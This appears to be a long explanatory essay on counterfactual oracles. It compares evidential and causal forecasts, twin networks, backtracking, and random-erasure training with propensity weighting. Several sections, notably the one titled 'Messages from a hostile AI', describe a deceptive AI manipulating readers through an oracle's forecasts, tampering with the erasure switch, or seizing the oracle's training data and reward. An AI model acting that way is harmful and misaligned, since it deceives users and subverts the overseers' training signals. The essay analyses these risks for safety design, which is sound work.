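A well-known telepathy case works the same way. *miracles and why not to believe them* describes experiments in which the parapsychologist Samuel Soal had people guess which of five animal cards somebody had drawn. One of them, Mrs Stewart, was right 9,410 times out of 37,100, when chance would have produced about 7,420 correct answers. The excess is about 26 standard deviations, so luck is not a serious explanation.

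The physicist E. T. Jaynes discusses the case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook on probability. Jaynes was not in the room, so he could affirm only that somebody had reported these data. Telepathy could explain the report, but so could error or fraud, which he thought more likely to begin with. Better scores would not have changed his mind about telepathy, because they would have made luck even less credible and left fraud as the best explanation. A predictor whose only evidence about a one-in-a-million switch is the log is in much the same position.

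Hubinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to any improbable condition. If someone asks a predictor for an exceptionally strong game of chess, the most likely players would be outstanding humans in 1990 and computers in 2022. If someone asks for a complete solution to AI alignment, published within a year, a genuine solution is so unlikely to appear that soon that the predictor may treat a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers as the more likely author.

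They also estimate how unlikely a condition must be before a hostile AI becomes the more likely explanation for it. Let m be the probability that a hostile and very capable AI already exists, and let c be the probability that the condition arises in an ordinary way. If such an AI would know which observations people condition on and would certainly fake them, the probability that it is behind the observation is roughly m/(m + c), which exceeds one half when c is less than m. If the AI would fake the observation only with probability s, the threshold falls to ms. In the tampering case, ms is 0.0001 × 0.5, or one in 20,000, so if the switch fires less often than that, most erasures will be forced.

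The result depends heavily on the assumption about s. A hostile AI might exist without knowing about a particular switch or having any reason to touch it, and then s would be close to zero. The relevant probabilities are also the predictor's own, not those of the person asking. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor might assign some condition a far lower probability than its users do, without their knowing it. They suggest asking it for the probability first, at least when the condition concerns the future.

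A very unlikely random draw could also make a predictor suspect that it was in a simulation, because the draw would be convenient for whoever ran the simulation. Hubinger and colleagues add that people in the predicted world might suspect this too and behave differently. Both worries are much weaker for a switch that fires every few months than for one that fires once in a million trials.

### Messages from a hostile AI

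In online discussions of counterfactual oracles, one commenter argued that a forecast of a rare branch could contain text written by a hostile AI. Suppose the oracle's task is to predict a newspaper's leading article a month from now, and that after an erasure a hostile AI comes to power within the month. That AI could print whatever it likes, including text that would persuade readers to build it sooner. An oracle that predicted the article accurately would output the same text. Because erasures are rare, people would usually read it a month before the AI would otherwise have existed.

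The AI would gain nothing from sending the message in its own world, where the oracle's answer stays hidden. It would have to make an effort there to benefit a world in which people read the answer, so the argument applies only to AI systems that make such sacrifices. The oracle only has to predict accurately. If several oracles make forecasts over overlapping periods, the message could pass from each forecast to an earlier one and reach people long before any single oracle could have foreseen it.

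*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists a more general form of this worry among the problems the design leaves unsolved. An AI or an unfriendly government might gain control of the data or reward that the oracle learns from. An oracle that predicted this might give answers that helped the hostile party at the users' expense. The post therefore objects to the 2017 paper calling its oracles safe.

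The original commenter concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Another replied that this was too categorical, because using them might still be the best option, depending on the probabilities. The reply is right, but the probabilities matter differently for numbers and for texts. If there is one chance in a thousand that a hostile AI sets the port company's share price to 0 instead of 100, the expected price falls only to 99.9. A text has many honest possibilities, each of them improbable. Suppose a million leading articles are equally likely and share 99.9% of the probability, and the remaining 0.1% is the chance of a hostile AI that would certainly print one particular message. That message is then about a thousand times as likely as any one honest article.

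Whether the oracle would answer with the hostile message depends on the form of the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a scoring rule under which the oracle does best by naming the most likely value and its probability. Here it would give the hostile message with a probability of 0.1%. Readers could at least tell from that figure that the article would almost certainly never appear. An oracle that instead drew an article at random according to the probabilities would produce the hostile message one time in a thousand.

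The choice of reading can affect how likely the hostile AI is. If the AI's rise is independent of whether anyone reads the answer, both readings give it the same probability, and a random switch offers no protection. But if the AI tends to cause unread answers, by tampering with the switch or getting rid of the readers, the evidential reading raises its probability. With the figures from the tampering case, that probability would rise from one in 10,000 to about 98%.

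Participants in the discussion also suggested two precautions. An oracle that forecast only a few minutes ahead would leave a hostile AI very little time to come to power. If people stopped using oracles for a while after each erasure, the message could not pass from one forecast to the next. But short forecasts are less useful, and the pause works only if everyone with an oracle observes it.

### When the evidential forecast is the right one

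For some purposes, 55 is the correct forecast for the port company and 99.5 is badly wrong. Suppose that whenever the forecast goes unread, an insurer pays the company the amount by which its share price is below 100. Over 100,000 forecasts, 999 go unread. A disaster has happened in 900 of those cases, and the insurer owes 50 for each, or 45,000 in total. If the insurer used the evidential forecast, it would charge about 45 for each unread forecast and just cover this. If it used the causal forecast, it would charge 0.5 for each and raise about 500.

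Anyone who plans for outages is in the insurer's position. A hospital that receives storm warnings by telephone must decide what to stock for days when the warnings don't arrive. Many of those days will be stormy, because storms bring down telephone lines. A plan based on average weather would leave the hospital short of supplies when it most needed them. Likewise, someone who arrives at the port company's office and finds last night's forecast unopened and the staff missing should take the unread answer as evidence of a disaster.

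Sometimes the goal is to predict the unusual world itself. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning a predictor on events that would slow down AI development, such as a severe solar flare, the destruction of chip factories, or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. They want a forecast of what human researchers would write over many years without powerful AI. An intervention that left the rest of the world unchanged would defeat this purpose. However, the predictor must still assign the event a higher probability than a hidden AI faking the evidence for it.

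The evidential forecast misleads people who use it to judge the value of reading the answer. In the port company's records, the share price would average 55 when the forecast went unread and 99.95 when the staff read it. A manager might conclude that each missed forecast cost the company 45 a share, and pay for a second communications line to ensure every forecast arrived. The line would not raise the share price, because the price after a disaster is 50 whether or not anybody has read the forecast.

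## What an intervention changes and what it leaves alone

To find out what a missed forecast costs, the port company's manager would have to compare the same nights with and without readers, as the causal reading does.

### Update, intervene, predict

The calculation first updates the probabilities of the background states on the available evidence. It then sets the reading to "none", regardless of what would normally determine it. Finally, it works out the outcome in each state from the rest of the causal model and averages the results.

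Suppose readers of the company's profit forecast react as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, so that the profit after a published forecast is 70% of what it would have been without readers, plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle publishes a forecast of 6 million, and the company makes 5 million. To find what it would have made without readers, we first subtract the forecast's contribution, which is 60% of 6 million, or 3.6 million. The remaining 1.4 million is 70% of 2 million, which is the company's profit without readers in a recession. The update is therefore that there must have been a recession. The intervention then removes the readers, and the prediction is 2 million.

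This is a unit-level counterfactual, meaning that it concerns one particular occasion and uses evidence from it. The causal forecast, E[F | do(E = 1)], comes from the same steps when the occasion has not yet supplied any evidence:

| Evidence from the occasion | Chance of a recession | Expected profit without readers |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 6 million |
| Somebody read the forecast | 18.5% | 6.07 million |
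| Somebody read it, and the profit was 8.5 million | 0% | 7 million |
| Somebody read it, and the profit was 5 million | 100% | 2 million |

An oracle has to answer before any profit can be observed, so it can target only the first row. The last two rows can be used afterwards to judge the effect of publication, which added 3 million in the recession and 1.5 million in normal times.

A smaller model from *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) separates conditioning, intervening and the unit-level counterfactual. X is a random number with mean zero, and Y is X plus a second, independent number of the same kind. Conditioning on Y being 3 makes the best estimate of X 1.5, because each number probably contributed about half. If somebody intervenes to set Y to 3, the best estimate of X is still 0. For the unit-level counterfactual, suppose X was 1 and Y was 2.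 X would still have been 1 had somebody set Y to 3. In a causal model without loops, an intervention affects only what lies downstream of it, so setting Y doesn't change X, just as setting the reading doesn't change the economy upstream of it.

### Two copies of one world

In 1994, Balke and Pearl introduced the twin network, a way of drawing such questions. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how to build one by duplicating the causal model, then, in the copy, deleting the arrows into the variable of interest and giving it the value one is asking about. The background variables are not duplicated, so the original and the copy share them. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) explains that this sharing relates the actual outcome to the counterfactual one.

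A dice game in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* shows how much it matters that the actual and counterfactual worlds share what the intervention leaves alone. A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. In the counterfactual game, the red die has a six on every side. Holtman gives a probability of 5/6 that the counterfactual score is higher than the actual one. This is right if the green die lands the same way in both games, because the scores then tie only when the ordinary red die also shows a six. If the player threw the green die again for the counterfactual game, the probability would be about 74%.

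*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network. People read the answer in one copy of the world and nobody reads it in the other. The oracle gives a single answer, and its reward depends on how well it matches the outcome in the copy without readers. Both copies have the same economy, and nobody reads the answer in the second copy by stipulation, so the target is the causal forecast.

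But nobody can look into the second copy to see what the profit was, so the diagram defines a target without giving a way to score an answer against it. For a training procedure, the paper refers to the coin-toss version in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, where some answers actually go unread.

Holtman's own oracle also defines its target without real erasures. It is an agent whose only action is to display text on a screen, and its design uses two models. The first, the "learning world", represents the real world, and a machine learning system fits a predictive model to observations from it. The second, the "planning world", uses that predictive model but changes it so that people always see a blank screen, whatever text the agent chooses. The agent finds the text that would best predict the state of the planning world two time steps later, then displays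 that text in the real world, where people can read it.

In the planning world, the screen is blank because the designer wrote it that way, so it is no evidence of a power cut, flood or saboteur. For the port company's share price, this oracle would answer 99.5. Holtman avoids the do notation, finding it poorly suited to more complicated counterfactual worlds, but blanking the screen is an intervention in the sense that notation describes.

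### Where to stop the answer

An answer can go unread because it never appears, because the reader doesn't look, because something else appears in its place, or because there was never an oracle to give it. An intervention must specify which of these happens, since they can lead to different forecasts.

Hiding the message is the smallest change. The newspaper comes out as usual, with an empty box where the forecast should be. If the newspaper doesn't arrive at all, depositors miss the article about the bank's losses as well as the forecast. Keeping the port's staff away from their screens would also leave the ships unloaded. An intervention on the reader therefore tends to change more than an intervention on the message, unless the model has a separate variable for seeing this particular answer. Stopping one reader from looking also doesn't stop a neighbour from passing on the number.

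Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the real oracle with a simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities, so that people have an answer and no reason to look for another. Under the bank-run formula from the beginning, if the newspaper printed 30% every morning, the chance of a run would be 24.6%, and that would be the real oracle's answer. With a fixed 50% it would be 47.6%, and with a fixed 0% it would be 8.1%. Each case has only one correct answer, so the oracle can't choose among self-consistent forecasts, but whoever picks the replacement largely determines the answer. Rubi and Johannes note that giving the oracle any control over that choice would be risky. The formula also assumes that depositors believe what they read, and they would probably stop believing a number that never changed.

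Rubi and Johannes work through what would happen if the oracle were removed altogether. People would build another, which would forecast a world without itself, in which people would build yet another, and so on. Answers would pass back along this chain until they settled on a self-consistent forecast, which is what the design was supposed to avoid.

Making oracles impossible would break the chain. Rubi and Johannes think a world without any AI systems could still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. They also know of no way to train an oracle to predict what would happen in such a world. A random draw can hide an oracle's answer, but it can't make oracles impossible. One commenter on their post proposed a milder supposition, in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. A second oracle would then be as useless as the first,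 so nobody would have a reason to build one.

Developers could ask an oracle to forecast a world where nobody reads its answer, without changing its belief that people will read it. Or they could try to remove that belief. Rubi and Johannes would prefer the second option but consider it much harder. Developers would have to find and delete the relevant knowledge inside the model, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it couldn't infer its situation from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

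### What people do about a blank screen

Even the smallest intervention has its own effects. People who expected an answer and got a blank screen may worry, ask again or consult another system. Holtman notes that people in the planning world might do the same.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning that E(F|E₁) is not E(F|E₁,E₂) has a counterpart for interventions. In the port example, a second unread answer mattered because it was further evidence of a disaster. An answer that goes unread because of an intervention is not evidence of anything, but do(E₁ = 1) still removes only the first oracle's readers. Removing the second oracle's readers as well requires do(E₁ = 1, E₂ = 1).

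The company's figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose two counterfactual oracles forecast its profit, and investors who find one forecast missing rely on the other. The first oracle's target is the profit when only the second forecast has readers, which is 70% of 6 million plus 60% of the second forecast:

o₁ = 4.2 + 0.6 o₂.

By the same reasoning, o₂ = 4.2 + 0.6 o₁. If the first oracle starts from 6 million, the second should answer 7.8 million, the first should then revise its answer to 8.88 million, and their answers keep rising until they converge on 10.5 million. With both forecasts hidden, the answer would be 6 million.

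A published forecast of 10.5 million is self-consistent, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Each oracle ignores its own readers, but together they reach the forecast that a single oracle would give if it accounted for its readers. Rubi and Johannes describe the same outcome if OpenAI and DeepMind each asked a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. In a bank run with several self-consistent forecasts, the two oracles might settle on any of them.

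Blanking every screen at once solves this in theory and would be easy to write into a planning world. But it makes that world less like ours, because people who have asked many times and never received an answer may behave quite differently from people who missed one forecast. With real erasures, someone would also have to coordinate oracles owned by different companies.

Some people would prefer the 10.5. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking a non-agentic AI what would happen if its output had no influence, for example because somebody deleted it immediately. Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who asks a question and reads the answer knows this supposition is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world".

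Heitzig proposes instead that the oracle report a set of values, chosen so that the outcome stays inside the set whichever part of it readers act on. The set always includes the outcome that would follow if the oracle refused to answer, which is in effect the blank-screen forecast. Under mild assumptions about how readers react, the oracle's answer for the company would be the range from 6 to 10.5 million.

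The objection is good if the reader wants to know what will happen after publication. It is weaker for someone like the bank regulator, who needs to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast to decide whether to act.

### A broken cause or a different history

So far, we have assumed that the screen goes blank without a cause. If the forecast really went unread because the screen was blank, something would have made it blank, and philosophers disagree about how much of the past to change to allow for that cause.

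An example from Frank Jackson, retold in Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022), shows that ordinary speech permits both answers. Two people stand on a high roof with no safety net below. One says, "If you jumped, you would die." The other replies, "I don't have a death wish. If I jumped, there would be a net." Neither seems wrong. The first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net, while the second holds fixed their own wish to live. The second statement is a backtracking counterfactual, because it changes something earlier to explain the jump.

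Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, reports that Lewis held such statements to be usually false. Lewis kept the past nearly as it was and let a small "miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature, bring about the event. Pearl replaced the miracle with a change to one equation in the model. Lewis hoped his analysis would imply that later events depend on earlier ones and not the reverse, but Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that it doesn't in many ordinary cases. Pearl's method avoids this problem because whoever draws the causal graph decides which way the arrows point.

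The alternative is to keep every law and equation and change the background. Von Kügelgen and colleagues turned this into a calculation that requires a causal model and a rule for how likely each alternative background is, given the actual one. They mention a simple rule from an earlier model of human reasoning, which keeps a background variable at its actual value with probability s, called the stability, and otherwise redraws it from its usual distribution.

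Apply this to the company. A historian knows that last year was normal and that people read the forecast, and asks what the profit would have been if nobody had. An intervention leaves the economy alone and gives 7 million. To backtrack, give the economy stability s, let the usual chances of 1% and 10% decide afresh whether the forecast goes unread, and keep only the histories in which it does:

| Stability of the economy | Chance of a recession in the altered history | Expected profit |
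|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 7.00 million |
| 0.99 | 2% | 6.90 million |
| 0.9 | 17% | 6.15 million |
| 0.5 | 53% | 4.37 million |
| 0 | 71% | 3.43 million |

In the bottom row, the historian's knowledge of the actual year has no effect, and the result is the evidential forecast. The rows in between move partway toward it. A recession is a good explanation for why nobody read the forecast, so letting the economy differ even slightly from the actual year makes recessions more likely.

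If an oracle answers in advance and knows nothing specific about the coming year, its backtracking forecast matches the evidential one. The chance of a recession is 20% in the actual history and also 20% in the altered one, whatever the stability s. Keeping only the histories in which the forecast goes unread then gives 3.43 million for every value of s. The two forecasts can differ only if the oracle knows something about the actual background.

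The answer therefore depends on which background facts may vary. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, let the modeller list those facts and hold the rest at their actual values. If the historian allows only the publisher's luck with deadlines to vary, the answer is again 7 million, as under an intervention. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves more generally that when each set of outcomes corresponds to exactly one background, some change of background always reproduces the effect of an intervention.

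The choice of background variables also affects which counterfactuals are true. Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* takes an example from Pearl in which a captain signals to a firing squad only when a court orders an execution. If the soldiers can fire only on a signal, then on the backtracking view a shot by one of them would mean that the captain had signalled. This no longer holds once the model allows a soldier to fire without orders. A random switch has the same effect for an oracle, because the answer can then go unread without a disaster.

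Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) hold in *Transporting the Past* that backtracking is appropriate when one is asking about another history under the same mechanisms, but not when one is asking about an outside manipulation. Psychologists cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues found that people tend to backtrack when asked about the causes of a counterfactual event, but mostly don't when asked about its effects. The counterfactual oracle is meant to remove the effects of reading, so the question about effects is the relevant one. But asking only for "the world where nobody reads this" does not rule out a world with a different history, so developers should also specify what stays fixed.

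### What the causal forecast takes for granted

The causal forecast requires a correct causal model, and ordinary records aren't enough to identify one. Suppose the company records its profits and whether anyone read the forecast, but not whether there was a recession. In its records, 2.8% of forecasts went unread, and the average profit on those occasions was 3.43 million. Recessions may have caused both the unread forecasts and the low profits, in which case the causal forecast is 6 million. Or profits may have fallen because lenders worry when they see no forecast. Removing the readers would then lower profits too, and the causal forecast would be 3.43 million. Both models fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

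The unit-level counterfactual requires even more, because it depends on exactly how each outcome arises from the background. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that neither observations nor experiments are usually enough to settle such questions, since only one of the possible outcomes ever happens to each unit. The 2 million in the first example came from taking the 70% and 60% in the reaction formula as correct.

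Without a causal model, the records narrow the causal forecast only to between 2.04 and 6.90 million, if all we know is that the profit without readers lies between 2 and 7 million. The profit averaged 3.43 million on the 2.8% of occasions without readers. On the other 97.2%, nobody observed what the profit would have been without readers, and it could have been 2 million every time or 7 million every time. Any more precise estimate depends on assumptions about the occasions when people did read.

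Prediction is harder for Holtman's oracle, because its learning system may never have observed a blank screen. Holtman treats real random erasures as one way to fill this gap. Another is to use past occasions when the screen showed the answer to a different question, since that answer would have told people as little about the present question as a blank screen would. This seems reasonable if people react only to the information on the screen. But people looking at a blank screen, unlike those who received an answer to another question, are still waiting for the answer they asked for and may be about to ask somebody else.

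Rubi and Johannes add that if nobody can check the counterfactual outcome from outside, training may favour an easily predicted version of the unread world over an accurate one. If the company's forecasts had always been read, an oracle could describe an unread world without recessions and forecast a profit of 7 million with complete confidence, because there would be no observed profit from an unread forecast to check it against.

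## Random erasure and when it makes the two forecasts agree

When a forecast is actually erased before anyone reads it, developers can compare it with what then happened, which they can't do when the unread world is only imagined. Whether these comparisons push the oracle towards the causal forecast depends on what causes the erasures.

### The training procedure

For each question, Armstrong and O'Rourke's system goes through four steps:

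1. Someone asks about a quantity F, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
2. The system makes a random draw, which erases the answer with probability p.
3. If there is no erasure, the reward is zero, and people read o.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic process computes the score S(F, o) once the outcome is known, and a learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the oracle.

Only the fourth step teaches the oracle anything. Published forecasts are far more numerous, but the oracle never learns how they turned out.

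Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes this as a variant of supervised learning, in which a system compares its outputs with correct answers called labels. Here the label is the observed value of F, and an erasure means that the system has picked the current episode for training. The learning is "online" because it continues while people use the oracle, so the oracle can adjust when the world changes. The oracle's output must not influence the labels, so people may see the question, but the output has to stay in protected storage until the system computes the score.

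### The best answer under this reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke write the reward as

R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. For their scoring rule, they choose a function g that is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and set

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o),

where g′(o) is the slope of g at o. If g(o) = o², this is the squared penalty from the bank-run example, apart from a term F² that the oracle can't influence after an erasure.

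The expected reward for an answer o is p times the average score after an erasure, because all other occasions contribute zero. Let m stand for E[F | E = 1]. Nobody reads an erased answer, so m is the same whatever the oracle says. The score contains F only as a multiple of g′(o), so its average after an erasure is

g(o) + (m − o) g′(o).

This is the height, at the point m, of the straight line that touches the graph of g at o. Because g curves upward, the line lies below the graph everywhere except at o. The average score is therefore at most g(m), and the oracle reaches g(m) only by answering m. As long as the answer can't affect the switch, the best answer is E[F | E = 1].

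The proof holds whatever causes the erasures. For the company whose forecasts go unread mostly in recessions, the reward is therefore highest for the evidential forecast of 3.43 million. When forecasts go unread, the average squared penalty is 5.1 for 3.43 and 11.7 for the causal forecast of 6. A developer who looked only at the scores would think an oracle had improved when its answer moved from 6 to 3.43.

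### What the random draw adds

Now suppose that the switch is the only cause of erasures and fires with the same probability p in every background state. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a state given an erasure is

P(u | E = 1) = P(u) p / p = P(u).

Averaging the unread outcome μ(u) with these weights gives

E[F | E = 1] = Σ P(u) μ(u) = E[F | do(E = 1)].

The reward still targets the evidential forecast, but the evidential forecast is now equal to the causal one.

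Randomised drug trials rely on the same argument. *On the distinction between the per-protocol effect and the effect of a treatment strategy* (Dahabreh, Ung and colleagues, 2024) sets out three conditions under which the average outcome among patients assigned a treatment equals the average if everyone were assigned it. The assignment must be independent of how the patients would fare under it, and it must have a positive probability. The third condition, consistency, is that patients who happen to receive an assignment fare as they would if somebody had intervened to give it to them.

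*Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) explains that randomisation balances the groups, on average, on unmeasured characteristics as well as measured ones. The oracle's developers therefore don't need to list what belongs in the background state. For example, a recession that no one has noticed yet is equally likely whether or not the forecast is erased.

The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw. Suppose the system erases every hundredth forecast instead. Unless recessions follow the same cycle, the erased forecasts are still a fair sample, and the best answer on those occasions is still 6 million. But an oracle that could count would have no reason to give good answers on the other 99. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, therefore has the system choose training cases after the learner has answered, using a draw that the learner can't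 anticipate. The learner then can't tell training cases from other cases, so good behaviour on the former implies good behaviour on the latter. Christiano expects less demanding arrangements to be enough in most applications and doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator.

### Twenty-six companies

Publishing a forecast can still make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the size of this error in a simple experiment with fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i, for i from 1 to 26. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input was a row of 26 numbers, with a 1 for the company in question and 0 for every other company.

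The network's error went to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The error on published forecasts should settle at a level we can calculate from the reaction formula, which adds 70% of the unread profit to 60% of the forecast. Once the network has learned an unread profit v, it forecasts v, and publication changes the profit to 0.7v + 0.6v = 1.3v. For a company with an unread profit of 6, the published outcome is 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts is about 19.1. More training can't reduce it, because the network already forecasts the unread profits exactly.

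Training on published outcomes would reduce this error, but it would also change the target. A forecast x that is still correct after publication must satisfy x = 0.7v + 0.6x, so x = 1.75v. For an unread profit of 6, x is 10.5. Repeated retraining on published profits would move the network towards that figure.

The experiment couldn't separate the two readings because the unread profits were fixed. Even if the profits had varied, the random erasures would still have prevented it from separating them. A test would need both the unread profits and the erasures to depend on something the network can't see, such as a recession. With the company's figures, a network should settle at 3.43 million if trained on such erasures and at 6 million if the erasure rate is constant.

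### "Is true" and "has been made true"

With a random switch, ordinary conditioning gives the same answer as an intervention. Huber argues more generally that, in causal models without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities, provided that one conditions on everything one has learned. Someone who blanks the readers' screens learns more than someone who finds out that a forecast went unread, because they learn that E = 1 has been *made* true, not just that it is true.

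To calculate this, Huber first considers what would happen in each background state if somebody set E to 1, which picks out one possible world per state. For the company, these worlds are a normal year with no readers and a profit of 7 million, and a recession with no readers and a profit of 2 million. Conditioning on the actual world being one of these two leaves the states with their original probabilities of 80% and 20%, so the expected profit is 6 million.

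A later version, Huber (2024), in *Intervening is Conditioning*, gives a formula that uses only the direct causes of E, called its parents:

P(F | E has been made 1) = Σ P(F | E = 1, pa) P(pa).

The sum runs over the possible values, pa, of E's parents. If E has no parents, the formula reduces to P(F | E = 1). A switch that depends only on chance has no parents. If it fired, the answer was made to go unread, so a predictor that can only condition on records can still give the causal forecast if it has a trustworthy record of the switch.

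Without a random switch, the predictor needs to know what the parents are, and records alone may not be enough to identify them. The formula also needs P(F | E = 1, pa), which is undefined if answers are always read for some value of the parents.

Huber concludes that causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they bring about, is a form of evidential decision theory that uses the decision maker's total evidence. On this view, developers choose between the oracle's two readings by asking for the outcome either given that the answer goes unread or given that somebody makes it go unread.

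### Unread answers that the switch didn't cause

As with the port, the automatic process should score only the answers that the switch hid. Suppose the company's switch fires 1% of the time in every state, so that it hides ten forecasts in 1,000, and missed deadlines leave another 18 unread, all of them in recessions. The best answer is 3.43 million if the process scores all 28, but (8 × 7 + 2 × 2)/10, or 6 million, if it scores only the ten that the switch hid.

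The random draw prevents confounding only in comparisons based on the draw itself. Dahabreh and colleagues make the equivalent point about trials in which some patients don't take their assigned treatment. Comparing patients by assignment needs no adjustment, but comparing them by the treatment they took generally does, because whatever led them to take it may also affect their health.

Researchers have met the same problem in futarchy, a proposal to choose policies by betting on their results. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes a hypothetical market on Tesla's share price in which all bets are cancelled unless the board fires Elon Musk. A low price in that market needn't mean that firing Musk would do harm. The board might fire him because the share price was already falling, or because its chair had come to hate him and planned to damage the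 company too. The market estimates the share price given that Musk is fired, but the board needs to know how intervening to fire him would affect the price.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt, which he expects to give good estimates of what happens without the change. One of his readers replied that bets would then have to be conditional on the rejection having been random. The reader is right, because a proposal with an even chance of acceptance on its merits has a 52.5% chance of failing, and only one in 21 of those failures is random. An earlier scheme of Hanson's avoids the problem by rolling two dice and letting a coin decide the policy if both show a one. Bettors then need only consider prices conditional on the double one.

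The opposite failure is a leak, in which the switch fires but people read the answer anyway. In the experiment, the company's profit is 6 when nobody reads the forecast. If one hidden forecast in ten leaked and had the same effect as publication, a network trained on all the supposedly hidden cases would settle on a forecast of about 6.19.

Discarding the leaked cases isn't always better. Suppose investors look harder for forecasts in recessions and find half of the hidden ones, but find none in normal times. Out of 100 erasures, 80 would remain from normal times and 10 from recessions. The best answer for the company with a causal forecast of 6 million would then rise to 6.44 million. Developers would have to prevent the leaks or count each remaining recession case twice.

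Randomising the erasure removes the arrows into it but not any extra arrows from it to the outcome, so the switch can still affect sales in ways other than hiding the forecast. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) discusses when a real action corresponds to an intervention in a model. The action should presumably change the intended variable in the intended way and leave other things alone. If the switch hides the company's forecast by taking its whole website offline, and this loses half a million in sales, the oracle will learn to answer 5.5 million, which is the correct causal forecast for a day without a website.

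### A switch whose rate varies

Developers might erase more forecasts in recessions because the oracle has few past recessions to learn from. Suppose they set each forecast's chance of erasure to 1% in normal times and 10% in recessions. Recessions are then over-represented among the erased forecasts, even though every draw is random, and the best answer under the original reward is 3.43 million.

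They can correct for this because they know the rates. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each erased outcome by the probability that the switch would erase it:

E[I_E F / e(U)] = Σ P(u) e(u) μ(u) / e(u) = Σ P(u) μ(u).

The propensities cancel and leave the causal forecast. Over 1,000 occasions, each of the eight erasures in normal times counts 100 times, and each of the 20 in recessions counts ten times:

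(8 × 100 × 7 + 20 × 10 × 2) / 1,000 = 6.

Developers can train an oracle towards this figure by dividing the reward in the same way, using I_E S(F, o)/e(U). The average reward is then the average score with each state at its original weight P(u), and the earlier proof holds with the causal forecast in place of m.

*An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) presents this as the Horvitz–Thompson method and gives two conditions for it. First, given the recorded background, whether an erasure happens must be independent of what the unread outcome would be. Second, every state must have some chance of erasure and some chance of no erasure, although the oracle needs only the chance of erasure if it is estimating just the unread outcome.

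Decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of several possible actions before somebody chooses one, already scale their payments this way. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes designs that choose the action at random, give every action a positive probability, and divide the payment by the probability of the chosen action. Traders then have the same expected payment as if every action were certain to be tested. For the oracle, dividing by the erasure rate changes the best answer only when the rate differs between states. Dividing by a constant rate would increase all the rewards by the same factor.

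To use the method, developers need to know which state held at each erasure and how likely an erasure was in that state. They don't need to know how common recessions are or how recessions affect profits. When they set the erasure rates themselves, they can get these probabilities from the switch's settings.

When they have to estimate the rates, as they would for missed deadlines, mistakes carry over into the forecast. If they thought the rate in recessions was 5% when it was really 10%, each recession case would count 20 times instead of 10, and the weighted reward would be highest for an answer of 5.33 million. If they failed to record the recession at all, they couldn't apply the weights.

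### States in which nothing is erased

Some developers might turn the switch off during recessions because investors need the forecasts most then. All erasures would come from normal times, and the oracle would learn to answer 7 million. Weighting can't help, because there are no erased recession cases to count more heavily. If profit in a recession with an unread forecast could be anything from 0 to 7 million, the causal forecast could be anything from 5.6 to 7 million.

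Statisticians call this a positivity violation. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) notes that the usual remedies change the quantity being estimated, so the estimate may no longer answer the original question. The company could apply such a remedy by forecasting the unread profit for normal times only. That is a good forecast if its readers know about the restriction, but an investor worried about a recession would learn nothing from it.

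Very rare erasures cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the rate is 1% in normal times and 0.1% in recessions. Out of 1,000 forecasts, 200 fall in recessions, and there is an 82% chance that the switch erases none of them. The weighted estimate would then be 7 million. A single recession erasure would count 1,000 times and lower the estimate to about 4.2 million. The method is right in the long run, but in most samples of this size it would be badly off. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) explains that moving the target towards cases with adequate overlap avoids such extreme weights and so reduces the variance of the estimates.

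### The cost in data

Even with a constant rate, the oracle learns slowly when erasures are rare. The standard deviation of the company's unread profit is 2 million, so the average over n random erasures has a typical error of 2/√n million. With ten erasures, the typical error is about 0.63 million, and there is an 11% chance that none of the ten falls in a recession. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 million requires 400 erasures. At a rate of 1%, this takes 40,000 forecasts, or about 110 years at one a day.

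A rate of 10% would cut this to 11 years. The oracle would still need 400 erasures, so people would go without the same number of answers during the learning period. Each score would also be delayed, since a forecast of the profit in three months can't be scored for three months.

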